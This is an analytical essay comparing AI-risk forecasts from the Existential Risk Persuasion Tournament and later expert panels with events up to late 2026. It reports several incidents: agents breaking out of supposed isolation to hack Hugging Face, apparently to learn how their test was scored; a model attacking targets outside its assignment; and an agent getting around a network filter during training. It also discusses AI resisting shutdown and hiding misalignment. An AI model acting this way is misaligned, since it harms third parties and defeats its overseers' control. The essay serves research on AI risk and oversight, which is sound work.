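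## How the forecasts compare with events up to late 2026

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had resolved. These were shorter-run questions, on subjects that included bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet. The organisers published their scoring in September 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the main results.

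### The tournament's AI questions

The participants badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

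| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| *Average* | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An average probability of 9.7% across four outcomes implies that about 0.4 of them will happen, and an average of 24.6% implies about one. All four happened. They aren't independent tests, because the same rapid improvement in language models led to all of them. Each group may therefore have made one large mistake rather than four, though it was about AI progress, the subject both groups most needed to get right.

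Other forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. The true scores fell far out in the upper tail of predictions by both AI experts and superforecasters.

### Why the experts didn't win overall

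Experts had an advantage on the AI questions, but over the full set of 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

One reason is that the experts did worse on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

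The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. Their AI forecasts may have been better partly because enthusiasm for their own subject happened to push them in the right direction. But the two fields had different experts, and there were too few questions to distinguish the effect of enthusiasm from that of knowledge.

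Many of the remaining questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and nearly everyone scores well on such questions. This also explains why the individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of several rare disasters a 5% chance of happening. For each disaster that doesn't happen, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.0025, while the no-change rule scores a perfect 0. For each one that does, the forecaster scores about 0.90 and the rule scores 1. Over a very large number of questions, the forecaster averages 0.0475 and the rule 0.05, so the forecaster does slightly better, but the rule looks better over a few years without a disaster.

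The no-change rule was useless for the AI benchmark questions, which asked how much would change. This counts somewhat against the skeptics in the institute's later adversarial collaboration, who started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Results on the 38 questions suggest that this assumption is good in general but poor for AI capabilities, though they don't settle whether it is also poor for extinction.

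Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy over individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend. The participants also far outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

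The organisers wanted to learn whether people who forecast well in the short run hold different views about the long run, and so far they don't. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This rules out a popular argument on each side, that people should worry less (or more) about AI because the more accurate participants do. The results don't refute Carlsmith's suspicion that successful forecasters are especially good at weighing familiar considerations, but they give no reason to think that this advantage, if it exists, favours a low or a high estimate.

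They are also weaker evidence of *no* relationship than they look, because 38 questions, many of them easy, measure forecasting skill poorly, and a noisy measurement shrinks any correlation with it. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measurement),

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. If the true correlation were 0.3 and only a quarter of the variation reflected skill, researchers would expect to observe 0.15. With 169 participants, that is right at the edge of statistical significance, and with fewer it falls short. (Both input figures are invented for illustration.) A moderate relationship could therefore exist and remain invisible until more questions resolve.

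The failed forecasts about AI bear most directly on timelines, and the tournament's own figures limit how much they should change anyone's estimate of extinction risk. Even assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was only 1%. Raising that estimate further would require a different view of what happens after AGI arrives, and language models' scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about that.

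### What forecasters have expected since

Since 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that heads of AI companies were warning about. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

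Several of these forecasts were soon out of date. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump was less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no model had solved before, according to a note under the institute's post.

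Something similar happened with forecasts of METR's time horizons. METR, formerly ARC Evals, is a research group that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. Its 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

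Superforecasters on the same panel expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2028, and experts expected it by 2030. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the 80% horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. At that rate it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and it would be hard to confirm with current tests because METR considers its measurements unreliable once a model's *50%* horizon exceeds 16 hours.

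The panel has slightly raised its expectations of AI. It rates AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

When forecasters keep being surprised in the same direction and keep revising in that direction, it suggests that they are still adjusting too slowly. Forecasters who use all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. This pattern could occur by chance over a few rounds, but forecasters who underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in 2021 and 2022 were still underestimating it in 2025.

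In 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming they do, an even chance that it will happen by 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with even odds by 2047, but in the XPT they had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. The two exercises had different participants and used different definitions. The 2026 definition is demanding. A system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The question is also partly about opinion, since the panel decides the answer. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its report of an earlier question because it had presented predictions of what the panel would say as if they were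 ordinary probabilities.

### Catastrophe in slow and fast worlds

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is essentially the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. Panelists answered once for a world in which AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and once for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The table compares their median answers, taken from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with those from the XPT.

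| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts in 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| *XPT superforecasters in 2022* | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| *XPT AI experts in 2022* | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For 2050 and 2100, the 2026 experts' forecasts resemble those of the XPT's superforecasters when they assume slow progress and those of its AI experts when they assume rapid progress. This doesn't show that the two XPT groups disagreed in 2022 only because they expected different speeds of progress, since the 2026 panel contains different people and most of the gap between the XPT groups remained when the organisers had both assume AGI by 2070. The two surveys' results are more alike in how much these assumptions raise the estimates. Assuming rapid progress multiplies the 2026 experts' estimate of the risk for 2100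 by five, and assuming AGI multiplied the XPT superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction by a little over four.

The panelists' reasons were similar to those of Carlsmith's reviewers. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters, or "warning shots", would frighten governments into adopting protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

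### Whether evaluators have found the dangerous capabilities

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the crux expected to bring a typical pair of opponents closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that AI can replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The concerned group put the chance of such a finding at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the finding would raise the skeptics' median probability of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

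Two findings published in 2026 come close to the subject. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In September, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that an OpenAI model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of AISI's simulated runs, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

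The first case shows that agents can coordinate without permission and gain unauthorized access to systems. The second shows that a model may attack something it was never asked to attack, though only in simulation. Neither shows that a model could copy itself onto other machines, obtain the money or computing power to keep running, and survive a determined effort to switch it off. METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks a model can complete, not whether it could operate independently.

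In its summary of the resolved XPT questions and its 2026 survey posts, the institute doesn't report that the crux has been met, so it counts as unresolved, with about three years left. Partial evidence of this kind will probably move the two sides by different amounts. Rosenberg and colleagues had anticipated this problem for questions such as whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous will imagine a system defying powerful governments, while a skeptic will imagine a harmless episode that meets the criteria only on a technicality.

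### Timelines and Incentives

The evidence on Carlsmith's first premise favours the reviewers who expected APS systems early. Hacking is one of the skills that count towards his low threshold for advanced capabilities. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI set that threshold itself, and it differs from Carlsmith's, but the classification is fairly credible because a company gains little by announcing that its product is dangerous.

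AI systems have also become good at predicting world events, which bears on strategic awareness. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate Metaculus comparison in the summer of 2026, a team of ten professional human forecasters still finished ahead of the ten best bots. But Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put the humans' lead at 0.26 points a question, far too small to distinguish from luck. The lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

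How fast this will continue is in dispute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to the institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish" about AI overtaking them on its benchmark, and argues that the full survey results were more cautious than the summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check the institute's fuller report.

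An APS system must also use its predictions to plan and pursue objectives over time, and the evidence that AI can do this is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both sets of results. So it isn't clear that an APS system exists yet, especially since Carlsmith's reviewers never agreed on how much planning or strategic awareness the term requires. But the Timelines premise is only that people could afford to build one by 2070. Wallace's 10% and Aschenbrenner's 25% now look much too low for that premise, and Carlsmith's 65% looks cautious.

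The Incentives premise is in even less doubt. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). The institute's experts expected the combined capacity of the world's largest data centres to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. Not all of this money is for AI agents, some panelists thought the boom was a bubble, and investors could still lose patience before anyone builds a reliable strategic planner. But in giving Incentives 20%, Thorstad claimed that strong reasons to build such systems would probably be lacking, and leading developers are already competing to sell agents that work on their own for hours.

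### Alignment Difficulty

There were other cases of unauthorised action in 2026 besides the July break-in. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

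Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned only if it comes from a flaw in the system's objectives, so some of these cases may not qualify. If an agent is told to hack a practice target and attacks a real company because somebody set up the test wrongly, it may simply be mistaken about where it is. The July case is harder to attribute to a mistake. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked. Breaking into another company's systems for that purpose is a recognisable case of gaining access as a means to something else, much like the simulated hiders who learned to lock away the ramps. It happened outside a toy environment, and the developer presumably didn't want its systems to attack strangers.

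This is evidence for the weaker versions of instrumental convergence that Thorstad distinguished. It shows that some capable agents will pursue useful means that their designers never intended. It doesn't come close to establishing *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, in which agents would take power from humanity if they could, because an agent trying to find out how its test is scored has no evident reason to do that.

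Thorstad also claimed that misguided behaviour becomes rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable. AISI found simulated attack rates of 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This appears to be the opposite of what he expected, but AISI counted only completed attacks, so the newer model may have been more skilful and no more inclined to attack. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

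Garfinkel expected clumsy attempts at seizing power to come first, while Carlsmith feared that systems would behave well until nobody could stop them. The agents in the 2026 incidents were clumsy enough to get caught, which supports Garfinkel's view for systems at this level of capability. But the incidents don't rule out that other systems were behaving well for bad reasons, because a successful deception wouldn't be reported.

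None of this evidence measures the premise directly, because the premise is about how hard safe systems are to build compared with unsafe ones. Developers have clearly not made their agents reliable yet, so Thorstad's 0.1% is even harder to defend than before. We don't yet know whether a few more years of effort would be enough, and the evidence is compatible with both Garfinkel's 15% and Kokotajlo's 75%.

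### High-Impact Failures

Nothing reported from 2026 approaches Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars of damage. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by the end of 2050 AI will cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it comes, will happen by 2031. The panel thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, many of which would involve no power-seeking by the AI. These forecasts are therefore consistent with Good Judgment's 25% for this premise.

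The timing of the incidents is more informative than their cost. They happened while developers were training or testing the systems, but the premise covers only deployed systems. If agents can do damage in the outside world before anyone decides to deploy them, the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add for routes outside his premises may be too small. Holding back an unsafe product would also protect people less than it appears to, and several of the more optimistic forecasts seem to depend on that protection.

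### Disempowerment and the pauses of 2026

Disempowerment, the premise superforecasters doubted most, depends on whether people can correct AI systems faster than those systems escape correction. The response to the incidents is the first real evidence on this. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would pause most other work with its most capable models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had also shelved the release of a newer model that didn't reliably stay within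 its authorised scope.

These pauses were expensive and not required by law, which lends some support to Aschenbrenner's prediction that visible failures would make people act. Soares had doubted that warning shots would change much, but they changed something, at least within these two companies.

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI resumed its largest run at the end of August, and about three weeks later another agent got past its controls. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's new policy makes a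 pause depend partly on how far ahead of its competitors it is. Carlsmith expected this kind of competitive pressure to weaken caution.

Governments have done less. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but only after their release. The institute's experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict an initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Some of those who expected a long wait thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. Such restraint works only while every leading company takes part.

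How much should all this change anyone's estimate? Suppose someone starts at Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment. They think that developers would pause after early incidents with a probability of 80% in worlds where humanity keeps control, and 60% in worlds where it eventually loses control. Seeing the pauses should then lower their estimate to

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 33%.

Someone who starts at the superforecasters' 5% would drop to about 4%. The 80% and 60% are invented, but plausible values would be close together, because even a pessimist expects people to switch off a weak system that misbehaves. The premise is about systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage and are working against the people who try to stop them, and 2026 produced no example. Events so far make Carlsmith's 40% slightly harder to defend, but most of his disagreement with the superforecasters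 remains.

Expert opinion does not fill the gap either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that 33% of surveyed security professionals expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. They were far more pessimistic than the superforecasters, but they have no more experience of such a situation than anyone else.

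### Questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The most relevant is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he hasn't, both groups will have excellent Brier scores, about 0.0001 and 0.008. If he has, both will have very poor scores, about 0.98 and 0.83. The result could therefore count strongly against the superforecasters but only weakly in their favour. Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research, the share of adults in the labour force, and the share of the US economy from software and information services.

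Most of the cruxes from the adversarial collaboration also have a 2030 deadline, and the two sides disagreed far more sharply about some of them. The table gives each side's median probabilities, using roughly the labels from Rosenberg and colleagues. Each question has detailed criteria, so an event that fits the label doesn't necessarily settle the question.

| By 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
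| Evidence of misalignment | 40% | 1% |
| AI that seeks power and resists shutdown | 30% | 5% |
| Evaluators find dangerous capabilities | 25% | 1% |
| Two escalating disasters with many deaths | 9% | 0.2% |
| AI skill at forecasting | 33% | 19% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% |
| Six-month pause | 5% | 3% |

The skeptics thought new mathematics more likely than the concerned group did, which fits their view that AI can become very capable without becoming dangerous. The misalignment question separates the groups best. If it resolves positively, the concerned group's median will score 0.36 and the skeptics' 0.98. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.16 and 0.0001. The result will show which group had a much better picture of how AI systems behave, but not how likely such systems are to take permanent control.

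The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead differ from those who forecast badly in their views about extinction. It will then have many more resolved questions for measuring forecasting skill, so another correlation near zero would be more informative than the first.

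## What limits the conclusions that can be drawn

The questions in the four exercises were about different disasters, and the organisers chose participants in different ways. Some of the difference between the headline figures therefore comes from the wording of the questions or the choice of participants.

### What each exercise counted as a disaster

| Exercise | What had to happen | Deadline | Does it count if people survive but lose power for good? |
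|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned reviews and Good Judgment's survey | Deployed AI systems permanently disempower nearly everyone, and this is an existential catastrophe | 2070 | Yes, if the forecaster considers it a catastrophe |
| XPT, extinction | AI causes the population to fall below 5,000 | 2100 | No |
| XPT, catastrophe | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Only if the takeover kills that many |
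| Adversarial collaboration | AI causes extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or yearly output below $1 trillion for at least a million years | 2100 | Only if such a collapse comes with it |

Carlsmith's 5% includes outcomes in which humanity permanently loses control to AI but nobody dies, which a forecast of extinction would not count. He treats a takeover that leaves people alive as a serious possibility. He thinks an AI could gain much of its power peacefully, for example by providing valuable goods and services. He also suggests that developers might train a system not to hurt people directly, yet leave it inclined to seek power in other ways.

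If the questions differed only in asking about extinction rather than disempowerment, everyone's probability of extinction should be lower than their probability of disempowerment. But the extinction questions allow 30 more years, and Carlsmith says that a later date would raise his figure. The adversarial collaboration also counted extinction that people bring about deliberately with AI, which his premises leave out. Suppose someone sees a 5% chance of an AI takeover by 2070 and another 5% between 2070 and 2100. Their probability of extinction by 2100 should be 2% if they think one takeover in five would kill everyone, and 8% if they think four in five would. The same view of how likely AI is to take control can therefore produce an extinction figure below or above the 5% for takeover by 2070.

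Even people who answered the same question may have pictured different events. Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe loosely and invites readers to substitute their own definition. He explains in a footnote why a stricter definition is hard to write. For example, if any large fall in the expected value of the future counted, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could be an existential catastrophe.

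Carlsmith considers permanent disempowerment less ambiguous than catastrophe, so it makes sense to compare estimates before the catastrophe premise is included. Carlsmith's first five probabilities multiply to 5.4%, and the medians of Good Judgment's superforecasters multiply to 0.5%. However, the superforecasters also gave 1% for all six premises together and 40% for Catastrophe, which implies 2.5% for disempowerment. Their estimate of the chance that AI will take control could therefore be lower than Carlsmith's by a factor of about ten or about two, depending on which of their answers one trusts.

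### Who chose the participants and who paid

Carlsmith wrote *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* as an employee of Open Philanthropy, as part of a project called Worldview Investigations, though he says in the report that the views are his own and not the organisation's. This background probably pushed his estimate up, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely take such jobs. He admits that the people he talks to most about these issues are "heavily selected" for being concerned, and that this probably distorts his thinking in ways he can't easily correct. When he chose his probabilities, he tried to allow for this and for his general sense that such specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, but no one can tell whether he allowed enough.

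Carlsmith explained in the comments under the reviews how Open Philanthropy found the reviewers. It approached a few because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other. It invited others to find out how thoughtful people with different backgrounds would react, and some volunteered after it wrote to the Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford. Seeking out people who disagree widens the range of estimates, though it doesn't clearly favour high or low ones. The spread from one in five million to more than 77% is therefore a poor guide to how much informed people usually differ. Mainstream machine-learning researchers were not a priority, which surprised one commenter, and nobody knows whether including them would have raised or lowered the median.

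Carlsmith's estimates may also have influenced other people's. One reader who tried the exercise reported being "hopelessly anchored on almost everything in the report", but still arrived at about 50%. The question documents for the XPT mentioned both Carlsmith's estimate and Toby Ord's 10%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that many others took those two figures as the upper limit of respectable opinion and didn't want to go higher. That would have lowered the highest forecasts, but it is only one participant's guess.

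There is no sign that Open Philanthropy's money raised the forecasts, although it funds work on AI risk and might be expected to prefer high numbers. The superforecasters it paid for gave a fifth of Carlsmith's original estimate, and he publicised the result himself. The superforecasters in the XPT, which Open Philanthropy did not specifically fund, also gave low figures. Its money may have had more influence on which questions people asked, since Open Philanthropy both employed Carlsmith and paid people to examine his version of the argument.

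Participant selection mattered most in the adversarial collaboration, where Open Philanthropy's staff referred people concerned about AI risk and the organisers chose both sides for their existing views. The starting medians therefore largely reflect recruitment, and neither measures what AI specialists or superforecasters think in general. How little the two sides changed their views is more informative, although people chosen for holding firm and opposite views may also be harder to persuade than most.

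### Carlsmith's revised estimate

In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith said that his estimate had risen to somewhere above 10%, though he hadn't pinned it down. He had become more worried about the second to fifth premises, from Incentives to Disempowerment, and was concerned that splitting the argument into so many premises had lowered his original estimate. In May he added the new overall figure to the report but left the six original probabilities unchanged.

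Doubling the total doesn't take a dramatic change in any one premise. If he kept 65% for Timelines and 95% for Catastrophe, he could get to 10% by raising Incentives from 80% to 95%, Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment from 40% to 47%, and High-Impact Failures from 65% to 77%. (These are not his figures, only an example of how small the changes could be.)

When Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to at least 10%, he moved away from the median of the ten public reviews he had by then, which was 2%. He had, however, told Soares that he might revise his figure for Disempowerment. He seems to have used the reviews as a source of arguments and given little weight to their totals, and he later treated the superforecasters' reviews in much the same way. By then his estimate was at least ten times their 1%, but most comparisons, including his own, use his original 5%.

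### How far to move when capable people disagree

Carlsmith accepted that when someone careful and well informed disagrees with you, at least one of you has probably made a mistake, and it may be you. But he gave several reasons for moving only slightly towards the superforecasters. He had read their written arguments, which hadn't changed his mind much. He was unsure how far to trust bare numbers from forecasters whose record is less proven on long-range questions. He had also taken into account beforehand that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

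The last of these reasons justifies changing an estimate only slightly, but not leaving it unchanged. Carlsmith acknowledges that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, their lower numbers have to make him less worried. This follows from the Bayesian rule that today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probability. The same rule limited how far any crux could be expected to move the skeptics.

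As an illustration with invented numbers, take someone who puts the risk at 10% and is waiting for a panel of forecasters to report. A high figure from the panel would raise this person's estimate to 18%. The effect of a low figure depends on how strongly they expected one:

| Chance they gave beforehand to a low figure | Their estimate after a high figure | Their estimate after a low figure |
|---|---|---|
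| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 80% | 18% | 8% |
| 95% | 18% | 9.6% |

In the middle row, for example, 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 18% = 10%. A low figure from the panel should change someone's estimate a lot if they had no idea what the panel would say, and very little if they were nearly sure the figure would be low.

Carlsmith hadn't written down a prediction, but he thinks he would have considered a lower figure more likely than a similar or higher one. If so, the small change he made to his estimate was about right. But anybody can claim afterwards to have expected a result. A reader who found the report convincing, and had never considered what careful outsiders would make of it, should change their estimate more than Carlsmith did.

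Carlsmith became somewhat more skeptical of his reasoning, partly because the XPT's superforecasters had also given low numbers. He counts it as similar evidence that investors and academic economists don't seem to expect the explosive growth that advanced AI might bring. But each further result of the same kind deserves less weight. Scott Alexander, who had lowered his estimate when he wrote *The Extinction Tournament*, later said that he wouldn't keep lowering it whenever superforecasters were unworried again. That is reasonable when the same people are involved, and most of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration had taken part in the XPT.

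In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration, one superforecaster made the case for deferring much more to superforecasters' doubts. He distrusted long arguments that fail to persuade careful forecasters, and he thought those doubts counted against the argument, though he didn't claim that superforecasters are well calibrated about extinction. He said academic philosophy is full of arguments that have plausible premises and delight their inventors but never win over the profession, and that seeing so many of them had taught him not to put much faith in argument.

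He conceded that the institute had picked the later project's skeptics for their skepticism, but said the superforecasters in the XPT were closer to a random selection and debate hadn't made them more worried either. Some of the more skeptical ones then had much more time and different experts, and still didn't become more worried. He thought it unlikely that only the less skeptical ones would have changed their minds under those conditions. One of the two specialists on the skeptical side agreed that the result was informative, because people with a very low initial estimate can easily raise it by a few points if discussion exposes gaps in their thinking.

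This is a good argument against being very confident in a long chain of reasoning that outsiders don't find persuasive, but it doesn't show that the outsiders' estimate is right. The skeptics also failed to persuade the concerned group, which included people with strong forecasting records, so by the same test their arguments aren't very convincing either. On the XPT questions resolved so far, there is no link between short-run accuracy and estimates of extinction risk. The superforecaster himself allowed an exception for arguments that depend on technical knowledge the audience lacks. He also thought that a one in 1,000 chance of extinction would be worth spending a small share of the world's income to prevent, so the subject would still matter even if the concerned group deferred to the skeptics completely.

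Kokotajlo argued for deference in the opposite direction. Carlsmith's summary of the review lists an "argument from minimal deference to pessimists" among Kokotajlo's reasons for a high estimate. In such an argument, giving a little weight to the other side can multiply a low estimate but hardly changes a high one. Someone who sees a 10% chance that Soares's 77% is the right figure can't consistently go below 7.7%, however safe they otherwise think AI is. Giving the same 10% weight to the superforecasters' 1% only lowers a 50% estimate to about 45%.

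The weakness is that the same reasoning would give a substantial probability to any disaster that somebody confidently predicts. The result depends on whether the pessimists' view deserves a 10% weight, and a reader who thinks it deserves only 1% gets a minimum probability of 0.8%.

The combined estimate also depends on how a reader averages the forecasts. A reader who trusts Soares and the superforecasters equally could take the ordinary average of 77% and 1%, which is 39%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) gives about 15%. The ordinary average makes sense if one of the two has the right model of the world and we can't tell which. The geometric mean is more natural if both know much the same facts but weigh them differently, which is how Carlsmith describes much of his disagreement with the superforecasters.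 With either method, a reader who gives real weight to both sides ends up well above 1% and well below 77%.

### Whether a single probability says enough

A forecast of 10% doesn't show whether the forecaster studied the question for years or guessed. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) makes a similar complaint about "p(doom)", the informal name for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that probability handles randomness well, but that most of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from ignorance.

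He illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know of one star, so the evidence makes you one-sixth confident that a star will come up. Up to four sides could have stars, so a star is four-sixths plausible. If someone insists on a single probability, you might say one-third, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

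Lohn suggests asking experts to divide their judgement into three parts that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). He then calculates:

- *Belief* = C, the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe.
- *Plausibility* = C + I, whatever the evidence against it hasn't ruled out.
- *Probability* = C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

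He applies this to the starting estimates from the adversarial collaboration and shows that the two groups could in principle have had the same Belief. He invented the percentages in the first three columns, since nobody asked the participants for them.

| | C | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

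In this version, the groups agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is, but disagree on how strong the case against it is and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think they meant this, because he counts the concerned group's precedent of extinct species as evidence for catastrophe and the skeptics' precedent of slow change as evidence against it.

The example also shows a problem with the method. Lohn's formula for probability in effect divides ignorance in the same ratio as the evidence, so very little evidence can put a person who knows almost nothing at 25%. If we divided the ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead, the skeptics would be at 25% and the concerned group at 50%, and their 250-fold disagreement would shrink to a factor of two. The three-part answer shows how much somebody claims not to know, but the hard part of turning it back into a probability is deciding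 how to divide that ignorance.

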